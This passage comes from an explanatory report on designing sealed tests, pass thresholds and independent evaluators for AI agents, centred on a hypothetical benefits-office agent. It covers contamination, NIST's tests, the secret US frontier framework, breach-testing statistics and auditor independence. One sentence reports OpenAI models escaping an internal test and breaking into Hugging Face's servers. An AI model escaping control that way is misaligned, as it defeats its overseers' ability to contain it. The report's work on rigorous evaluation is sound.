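The ministry then pilots the questions with additional officers. If nearly all of them miss a question, the most likely explanation is that it is badly worded or the answer key is wrong. The ministry can also run the questions through a different AI system on its own computers, once with the case file and once without. If the system can answer a question without the file, perhaps because the answer is just the standard rate, the question is no use. Two people should also mark the same batch of answers independently. If they often disagree, an agent's score could vary by several points depending on who marked it, a serious problem when the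 agent is close to the pass mark.

### Sealing and replacing the questions

Suppose 650 questions survive the pilot. The ministry could publish 50 with answers, so that developers can learn the format, seal 200 for the first test and keep 400 in reserve. It should allocate them at random, so that the groups are about equally hard. An agent that then gets 97% of the published questions right but only 84% of the sealed ones has probably trained on the published ones, or its developer has tuned it to them. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck. (How many questions a reliable verdict needs is a matter for the pass mark.)

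Few people should be able to open the sealed file, and a log should record who does. Putting a long random string of characters in every copy also helps, because a model that can later complete the string has almost certainly been trained on the file.

Each use of a question makes it less secret. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and may keep it in its logs. To avoid this, the ministry can run the agent on computers that it or the evaluator controls. Otherwise it should retire each question once the evaluator has used it, and with two tests a year it would need 400 new questions a year. Many old answers would soon be wrong anyway, because benefit rates change.

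Developers can also learn about the questions from their scores. A developer that resubmitted every week and saw which questions its agent had missed could fit the agent to the sealed set without reading it. The ministry should therefore limit resubmissions and report totals and types of mistake, but not which questions the agent missed.

### What secrecy buys

All this work mainly guards against *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies in a system's training data. The most direct way to measure contamination is to write new questions that match an old public set and give both to the same models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioning more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, and keeping the new ones private.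 Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models that had more or less memorised the old ones tended to show bigger drops. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) found signs of memorisation in a widely used coding test. They gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for bugs in the public test, but at most 53% for software projects outside it. Some of this gap may come from models knowing famous projects well rather than having seen the answers. Either way, the public score would be a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's private code.

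Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact gaps may not apply to current ones. But a gap of 8% could let an agent for the benefits office reach the 90% pass mark when it really gets only 84% of claims right. The ministry can't tell beforehand whether a particular agent has this problem.

Secrecy also makes coaching harder but doesn't prevent it, as companies preparing for China's test have found. And it lets a government use material that it could not publish, such as real medical images or instructions for an attack.

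### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST ran sealed tests of face recognition long before anyone needed them for chatbots. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers against photographs the developers have never seen. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother, one of the scientists in charge, called this the gold standard because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat".

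Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that NIST provides no training images and that the software may not learn from the images it sees during the test. Before the test, NIST checks that the software gives the same output on its machines as on the developer's, using images that need not resemble the test images. The software may not contact any server. If it tries, NIST stops all tests for that organisation, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation.

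A developer may submit software only once every four months, partly to slow any tuning to the test data. The limit still applied to the main tests in 2025, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), which the agency keeps up to date.

The tests are very large. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which covers picking a person out of a database, used 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people, plus smaller sets of webcam, side-view and press photos. The same year, NIST compared error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers.

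NIST publishes the results by name. More than 350 algorithms now appear in its test of whether two photos show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In a category based on border photos, an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th. It missed about 1% of true matches when set to accept only one false match in a million.

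The criteria are public even though the photographs are secret. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) shows that, for a test on video footage, the agency published a draft test plan on 23 January 2024, took public comments until 29 February and released the final plan on 7 March, four days before submissions opened. Developers knew that the footage would include crowded airports, steep camera angles and people more than 300 metres away, but they didn't have the footage itself.

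This arrangement is difficult to copy for the most advanced language models. In a face test, the photos either show the same person or they don't, so marking is easy. Because the software runs on NIST's machines and can't send anything back to its developer, NIST can reuse the same photographs for years. The leading AI companies guard their models closely and usually give testers only remote access, so testers have to send the company their questions.

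CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation, are studying how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, under an agreement described in NIST's *Announcement* (2026). For now, the ministry would do better to have the agent run on government computers, if the developer agrees.

### The AITE platform

In July 2026, NIST applied the idea of a sealed test to general AI models with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary. *Data providers* bring a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. *Model providers* submit models, which NIST tests in the order they arrive. The data providers learn how well the top models perform their task, and the model providers learn how their models compare with competitors' models on data that none of them has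 trained on.

AITE opened with three tests and the results for one example, an open-source model from autumn 2025. The number of trials comes from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the scores from its *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
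| Checking whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Spotting public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost, a weighted mix of false alarms and misses | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The model did worse on the genetics test than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time on average. Its developer couldn't have discovered this from a public benchmark, because none included the questions.

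AITE is still very small. NIST plans to accept only a few more tests and models in the current phase, but hopes to have hundreds eventually. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

An American benefits office could, in principle, become a data provider. NIST would protect the office's case files as controlled unclassified information, and the office would learn, without running its own test, how well various models calculate entitlements. But AITE sets no pass marks, and it tests models rather than complete systems like the office's agent.

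### What secrecy costs

NIST keeps its test data secret but publishes its rules, while the American framework for frontier models makes neither public. Its benchmark and threshold are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rest of the framework was not classified as of early August, but the White House chose not to publish it.

The companies have seen the framework, though. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and smaller companies attended the August meeting, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. This is close to the reverse of NIST's arrangement. The test questions are presumably still secret from everyone, but the developers have read the rules for judging their products and the people who will rely on those products have not.

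In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of an outside evaluation, which is to independently confirm or dispute the developer's safety claims. Under the framework, outsiders don't know who the evaluators are, what they assume or whether they are competent. People may therefore suspect that a model passed or failed because the White House likes or dislikes its developer. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a "covered model" or the evaluation criteria.

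The Federation of American Scientists worries more about mistakes, because the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. If a fault makes one of the benchmark's hacking tasks impossible to complete, every model will fail that task and look slightly less dangerous than it is, and a model that belongs above the threshold may fall below it. Publishing the criteria would satisfy much of Londoño's complaint but wouldn't fix the faulty task.

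Secrecy may also favour large companies. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to President Trump with 27 other organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that sharing the framework only with the biggest developers puts smaller and open-source ones at a disadvantage, but they too accepted that the government may have to withhold parts of it (ARI, 2026).

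### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework on 7 August 2026. It got no documents and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the criteria for deciding who gets early access to a model. The complaint expressly leaves out the classified benchmark and thresholds.

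In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy points out that safety researchers now working on this problem can't know whether the government's review tests for it.

The first batch of records came quickly. Marcus (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that it ran to 132 pages, nearly all redacted. The same day, the two sides filed a report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

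The government refused the narrower request in full on 30 October, withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages), according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the framework, seven pages dated 31 July. Another is a draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model.

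The government says it is withholding the framework mainly because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cites covers only classified material, but a White House official had told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified. So the government has either classified it since or changed its mind about what it contains. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

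The security argument is quite strong for most of these records. A list of the companies that hold an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal it. The government gives a narrower reason for keeping the names secret: they come from the developers' confidential customer lists. There are also good reasons to classify the benchmark, which Protect Democracy isn't asking for. Its tasks may involve unfixed software flaws or reveal what the NSA can do. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also keep a model's score just below it.

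The argument is much weaker for the seven-page framework. Many company employees have already read it, and it's hard to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing who conducts the review or whether a developer can appeal. The framework may well contain some sensitive passages, but the government says it can't safely release any part. A judge can test that claim by reading the document in private.

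### Making a secret test easier to trust

The obvious remedy is to publish the criteria and keep the questions secret, as NIST does with its video test. The government could say which skills a cyber benchmark measures, how evaluators mark the tasks, what happens when a system scores above the threshold and how a developer can dispute a result. It could still keep the tasks and the threshold classified.

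Jake Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI safety work at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that CAISI should publish a tier of tests alongside the classified ones. Critics object that publishing a test shows adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that this question was settled long ago in cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason.

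The comparison supports publishing methods better than publishing questions. A good encryption algorithm still works when everybody knows it, because the key stays secret. In a sealed test the questions serve as the key, since a developer can train on them once they are public. Taylor's public tier would still be useful for comparing products and letting outsiders check the method, but the government would have to keep replacing that tier's questions.

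A second evaluator with security clearances, such as one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could check the questions and find the faulty hacking task. This would take up part of a short review, unless the centre checked the benchmark before any model arrived. The public would also have to trust the centre's findings without being able to check them. An assessor that reported to Congress would be more independent of the NSA than one that the Defense Department pays.

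Publishing retired questions lets outsiders inspect them. This would suit the benefits office well. After each test, the ministry could release the 200 used questions with their answers and marking rules, and welfare lawyers could look for mistakes. If they found that eight of the published answers were wrong, the ministry could mark the test again and see whether the agent still passed. The ministry would need to write 200 new questions each time. For hacking tasks, the government would have to wait until software makers had fixed the flaws involved, and it should probably never release questions about making a pathogen.

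None of this would stop an agency from quietly changing the questions or the pass mark after seeing how a favoured company's model had done. A *cryptographic commitment* can expose such changes. Before the test, the agency puts the questions, answers, marking rules and pass mark in one file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint. Outsiders can't reconstruct the file from it, and the random string stops them from testing guesses about the file's contents. (Without the string, anyone could recover a committed pass mark by trying every number from 0 to 100.) After the test, the agency gives the file to an auditor, who runs the same calculation and compares the result with the published fingerprint. The two will differ if anyone has changed the file, even by a comma.

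The ministry can also fingerprint each question separately, with its own random string, so that it can release retired questions and keep the rest sealed. The NSA could do the same for its benchmark and threshold and let cleared congressional staff check them later, without revealing anything to a foreign government.

A commitment doesn't prove that the questions were good. It also doesn't prove that the evaluator used them, unless the auditor compares the file with the test logs. And the ministry must publish only one fingerprint per test. If it published fingerprints for ten different sets of questions, it could later reveal whichever set suited it.

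## Setting the pass thresholds

A ministry that demands 90% accuracy and at most 1% breaches needs a basis for those figures. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework both rely on acceptable risk without putting a number on it. They propose that a public authority first set the failure probability it will accept and the conditions in which that limit applies, and that engineers then test whether the system meets it. Setting the limit is a value judgement, so officials shouldn't leave it to the engineers.

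### From harm to a number

The ministry can start with the harm it would tolerate in a year. Suppose that in 1,000 of the office's inquiries each year, the caller is after somebody else's record. If the ministry will accept at most ten wrongful disclosures a year, the agent may give way in 1% of these attempts:

tolerable breach rate = tolerable harms per year ÷ attempts per year

If the ministry will accept only one disclosure, the ceiling drops to 0.1%. The inputs to this calculation are guesses. Nobody knows how many callers are lying, and a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again. Some of the ten disclosures are also more serious than others, and the ministry may want a separate, much lower ceiling for addresses.

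The pass mark should also depend on how many errors the ministry's staff could find and correct. If the agent handles 50,000 claims a year, 90% accuracy means 5,000 wrong payments. A simple count of errors treats a two-cent error the same as one of $122 a week, the single parent's possible loss in the sample question. Adding a limit on the share of claims that are wrong by more than, say, $50 would fix this.

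### Who pays for a mistake

A *wrong pass* approves a system that is worse than the threshold. A *wrong fail* rejects a system that is good enough.

A wrong pass mostly harms claimants, who may miss rent or have their files leaked. A wrong fail loses the developer a sale and leaves the office with its backlog, which also hurts claimants who are waiting for money. When officials discuss the threshold, the developer and the office will probably be there with figures for what a delay costs, but the claimants probably won't be present.

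Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the two costs into a standard of evidence. (Kaur works at the research lab of a security company, APIsec, but the mathematics is standard.) Let L be the cost of a wrong pass divided by the cost of a wrong fail, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Approval makes sense only if the test result multiplies those odds by no more than

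τ = 1 / (L × O)

Suppose the ministry considers a wrong pass 100 times as bad as a wrong fail and starts from even odds that the agent is unsafe. To justify a pass, the test result must cut those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a breach rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%, each attempt the agent resists multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, so it must resist 915 attempts in a row. If the ministry considers a wrong pass only ten times as bad, the agent must resist 458.

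L and O are still opinions, but to use the formula, the ministry has to state them before anyone has seen a score.

### Pass marks, ceilings and triggers

The 90% is a pass mark the system must reach, and the 1% is a ceiling it must not exceed. A *capability threshold* marks the level of skill at which extra duties begin, as with the secret cyber threshold in the American order, so crossing it isn't a failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that when a member company's model crosses one, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards and then judge separately whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

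Every test score has a margin of error, and the cautious way to read it depends on the kind of threshold. The low end of the margin should be above a pass mark, and the high end should be below a breach ceiling. The high end also matters for a capability threshold, because otherwise a dangerous model that scored low by chance would not be subject to the requirements that the threshold triggers. If the threshold is 50% on a hacking test and a model scores 48%, give or take five points, it is safer to treat the model as having crossed it.

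### Compared with what?

All the figures so far are absolute, but the ministry could instead require the agent to do at least as well as its officers. If officers get only 87% of claims right, rejecting an agent that gets 88% right would leave claimants slightly worse off. But a relative threshold accepts the office's current standard, however poor, and an agent can match the officers' average while making a new kind of mistake that nobody is watching for.

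The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises in *Best Practice* that human baselines should themselves be statistically robust. A casual baseline for the benefits office would be badly skewed, because the ministry threw out questions on which its experienced officers disagreed, and officers will do well on the rest. At a minimum, the ministry should test ordinary officers who haven't seen the questions, working at their normal speed.

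Relative thresholds also need more data, because both sides of the comparison are uncertain. Kaur calculates that if one model causes harm 1% of the time and another 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving the officers and the agent the same questions may help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends McNemar's test for matched trials, which uses only the cases where the two sides got different results.

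Dangerous capabilities are usually measured against tools people already have, such as a search engine. A model that helps no more than a web search adds little risk. But if the comparison is with AI models already on sale, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so an absolute limit is needed as well.

### How many questions

Consider an agent whose true accuracy, over all the claims it might ever meet, is 88%. It ought to fail. Its chance of getting the required 180 right answers on 200 questions is the sum, for every k from 180 to 200, of

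C(200, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(200−k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 200. There is a shortcut. On average the agent gets 176 right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.88 × 0.12), or 4.6. The pass mark is less than one standard deviation above the average, and the normal curve puts the chance of reaching it at about 22%. (The exact sum is 22.7%.) So more than one in five such agents would pass by luck.

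On a 2,000-question test, the agent averages 1,760 right answers with a standard deviation of 14.5. It needs 1,800 to pass, so its chance of passing falls to about 0.3%. The longer test also fails fewer agents that should pass. An agent with a true accuracy of 92% fails about 12% of the time on 200 questions and less than 0.1% of the time on 2,000.

The ministry has only 600 sealed questions, counting the reserve, not 2,000. Using them all at once would cut the 88% agent's chance of passing to about 7% but leave none for the next test. The ministry could instead require a margin. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends that, for AI systems in general, a system should pass only if its measured failure rate is below the limit by a set amount, with the tolerable chance of each kind of error fixed beforehand. But with a fixed number of questions, a stricter pass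 mark makes wrong passes less likely and wrong fails more likely. To hold the chance of a wrong pass to 5% on 200 questions, the ministry would have to require 188 right answers, or 94%. The 92% agent, which deserves to pass, would then fail 82% of the time.

All of this treats the 200 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the particular questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions, and its margin of error is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The paper compares 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and according to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark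 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The benefits office needs generalized accuracy because the system will have to serve next year's claimants, not just answer the questions in the sealed file.

Keller and colleagues also recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability together. These often give narrower margins from the same data, but they require more assumptions. They can also help identify suspicious questions, which would be useful to a ministry that writes 200 new ones for every test.

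### How many attacks

Breaches are rare, so the arithmetic changes. If an agent's true breach rate is 1%, it gets through n independent attempts without a breach with probability 0.99^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs enough clean attempts to push this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

That makes 299 attempts without a single breach. If the ministry allows one breach, the condition becomes

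0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

and the evaluator needs 473 attempts. The table continues the calculation. In every row, an agent with a true breach rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column gives the chance for a good agent, one that breaches in only 0.5% of attempts.

| Breaches allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
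| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

Requiring a perfect record therefore takes the evaluator less work but fails too many good agents. The ministry's rule, which allows ten breaches in 1,000 attempts, is too lenient. An agent with a true breach rate of exactly 1% would pass 58% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time. If the ministry wants 95% confidence that an agent's true rate is below 1%, it can allow only four breaches in 1,000 attempts.

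If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. *Physical AI* gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50, so a short demonstration without failures proves very little. Levy and Perl use aviation as a model, where a flight control system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, proving that through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation instead relies on strict control of how engineers write and check the software.

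The same limit applies to catastrophic misuse of AI. Kaur calculates that it takes 2,995 clean attempts to show a harm rate below 0.1%, and almost 300,000 to show a rate below one in 100,000. If a ministry can't tolerate even that rate, a bigger set of attacks won't be enough, and the ministry needs other evidence, such as the presence of a safeguard that physically blocks the action.

### Related questions count for less

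These formulas assume that each attempt tells the evaluator something new. In practice, evaluators often write one scenario and vary the wording. Suppose the 1,000 attempts consist of 40 stories, each told in 25 ways. An agent that resists one version of the phone-approval story will probably resist the others. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

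Here m is the number of versions per story, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a story, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 25 and even a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 attempts count as only about 294 independent attempts. That is slightly too few to support the 1% claim, even if the agent resisted every attempt. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and that a full model of the clusters is better, but under either method, clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence.

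Repeating questions has the same problem. Asking each of the 200 sealed questions ten times produces 2,000 answers, but if the agent always answers a given question the same way, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is still 200. Kaur counts a skilled attacker's hundred attempts, each building on the last, as one trial.

### Averages, worst cases and repeated tries

To stop a good average from hiding a poor score on hard cases, the ministry could set a separate floor for them, say 75%. But the proportional sample contains only 30 hard cases. If the agent gets 24 right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy on them runs from 63% to 90%, which is too wide to tell whether it meets the floor. Evaluators who use the textbook error bars might not notice this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that these error bars are usually far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A floor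 is therefore another reason to include more hard cases. The ministry also shouldn't set floors for twenty groups, because even a good agent would probably miss one by chance.

A threshold must also state how many tries it covers. An agent that breaches in 1% of attempts will give way at least once to 26% of attackers who try 30 times:

1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26

A ceiling of 1% per attempt is very different from a ceiling of 1% per attacker, because an attacker can try many times. Counting the best of several tries makes sense when the evaluator wants to know what a determined attacker could get. It would be an absurd way to set the pass mark for an agent that decides claims, because each claimant gets only one decision. An agent that gets a claim right only 60% of the time would score 99% on the best of five independent tries.

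Developers' reports count attempts differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Some reports gave a rate of 0% without saying out of how many, so readers can't rule out that it was rounded down. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials.

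### When a machine does the marking

The entitlement questions have numerical answers, so marking them is easy. Deciding whether a long conversation disclosed something is harder, and evaluators often give such work to another language model. That model makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation:

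reported score = a × true score + b × (1 − true score)

where a is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and b is the share of wrong answers that it also accepts. Take a lenient grader that accepts 99% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It will report the 88% agent at 90.7%, a pass. A stricter grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will report a 92% agent at 87.8%, a fail.

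Evaluators can undo the bias if they know a and b:

true score = (reported score − b) / (a − b)

They estimate both by having people mark a sample of the same answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a rather poor grader, about 200 human-marked answers were needed to bring the width of the confidence interval below ten percentage points. An interval of about that width is far too wide to separate 88% from 90%, so an evaluator who wants a precise verdict needs a better grader or many more human-marked answers.

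With breaches, false alarms are the main problem. A grader that flags 2% of harmless replies will give even a flawless agent a breach rate of 2%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by moving the threshold. If the grader catches 90% of real breaches and flags 2% of harmless replies, a true breach rate of 1% would be measured as 0.02 + (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.01, or 2.88%. The evaluator uses that as the new ceiling, then lowers it to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. The benefits office has a simpler option. The grader would flag about 30 replies in 1,000 attempts, and an officer could read them all in an afternoon. Someone should also read a sample of the replies the grader didn't flag, to look for breaches it missed.

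### Results too close to call

*AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method for testing AI agents, allows a third verdict besides pass and fail: inconclusive. It uses the Wilson interval, which holds up better than the textbook one on small samples. For a measured score p on n questions, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The agent passes if the whole interval lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. In the paper's example, an agent completed 50 trials against a threshold of 85%. The lower end of its interval was 78.9%, so the verdict was inconclusive.

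On the 200 sealed questions, this rule makes 189 or more right answers a clear pass and 171 or fewer a clear fail. The 17 scores in between are inconclusive, including the 180 that the ministry originally called a pass. This is awkward for an office that wants an answer, but 200 questions are too few for a firmer one.

The ministry has to decide beforehand what to do if a result is inconclusive. It might draw a fixed number of reserve questions and pool all the answers, though testing in stages needs its own correction for the extra chances to pass. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outside assessors often concentrate on repeating results near a threshold. If the result is still inconclusive and the possible harm is serious, the ministry should fail the agent, since the developer can improve it and have it tested again.

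### Are thresholds arbitrary?

The exact figure of 90% is arbitrary, as speed limits and drinking ages are. An agent that scores 89.9% is practically the same as one that scores 90.1%, and the ministry could have defended 88% or 93%. But officials who must pass or fail an agent will draw a line somewhere, and without a stated threshold they will draw it privately, case by case.

The more serious complaint is that people will game the threshold, and exam results show that they do. Since 2012, teachers in England have checked whether six-year-olds can sound out 40 words, testing each child in person and marking the answers themselves. The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014) shows a spike in the number of children scoring exactly 32, the pass mark, in both 2012 and 2013. In 2014 the department withheld the pass mark until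 the check was over, and the spike disappeared.

A steep rise around 32 returned in 2016, though it was milder than in the first two years, Whittaker reported in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’*. The pass mark had been 32 every year, so teachers could easily guess it. It didn't change until 2026, when it fell to 31, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment*.

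New York's high school exit exams had a similar problem. Teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs, according to the abstract in the University of Michigan's *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016). *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, attributes the manipulation to the design of the exams and to letting schools mark them, and reports that a series of reforms ended it.

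In both cases the markers cared about the result and had some discretion. An evaluator who gains nothing from a pass and works from a fixed answer key has much less reason and less opportunity to do the same. The benefits office's own staff would be a worse choice, especially for judging whether a borderline reply was a breach. The ministry also couldn't count on spotting manipulation afterwards, because the spikes showed up among very large numbers of children, and six bidders will never produce enough scores to reveal one.

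Developers can game a threshold without interfering with the marking, by improving the agent only until it just passes. This is legitimate, and the ministry should expect it. It should set the pass mark at a level of performance it would accept, not at a lower one in the hope that developers will exceed it.

Withholding the exact pass mark until after the test would help, provided the ministry has already fixed it. The ministry can prove that it has by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the mark beforehand. Developers would still need to know roughly what to aim for, so the ministry could publish how much harm it will tolerate but withhold the required score. It may also have to adjust that score when it replaces the questions, because a new set may be harder. The English check, whose words change every year, allows for this. The ministry should also fix the method of adjustment in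 advance.

The best argument for setting a threshold beforehand is that people may otherwise adjust a score after seeing it to get the result they want. Suppose the agent gets 178 out of 200, or 89%, and the office has a backlog and wants to buy. The developer argues, perhaps correctly, that three of the questions the agent missed were ambiguous. Without them, the score is 178 out of 197, or 90.4%. Nobody has lied, but the search for ambiguous questions covered only those the agent missed. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria in advance, partly to prevent this kind of reframing. For the benefits office, the criteria should include a rule for disputed questions: someone who hasn't seen the agent's answers reviews all 200, and the ministry strikes out any that person finds faulty.

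## Choosing the evaluator and securing its independence

The ministry has its questions, error limits and a plan for 1,000 breach attempts, and now needs an evaluator to run the test. An evaluator that wanted the agent to pass could help it a great deal without breaking any rule, for example by scoring borderline replies as acceptable or assigning its least inventive staff to the red-teaming.

### Who appoints the evaluator

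Companies that need an outside inspection usually pick the inspector. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the choice to the developer, and a new Illinois law appears to do the same. The Illinois law requires large AI developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with it (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Letting the developer choose can skew the result even if every evaluator is honest. The 88% agent has a 22.7% chance of passing the 200-question test by luck. Suppose its developer hires three evaluators, each with its own 200 questions, and submits only the best report. The chance that at least one of them passes the agent is

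1 − (1 − 0.227)³ = 0.54

so a bad agent now passes more often than not. To prevent this, the ministry could accept only tests that it knew about before they began. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and want auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

It would be simpler for the ministry to appoint the evaluator itself. It shouldn't leave the choice to the benefits office, which wants the agent to work. Since ministries have favourites too, it could draw the evaluator by lot from a list of qualified candidates.

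### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how appointment and payment affect inspectors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the safeguards were quite strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report.

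In practice, nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

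- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would recheck.
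- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise rechecks at plants under the old system. In 29% of audits, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the recheck found it above. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as the English phonics scores clustered at the pass mark. In their summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

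Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the pool paid them. So the improvement didn't come simply from drawing more honest auditors.

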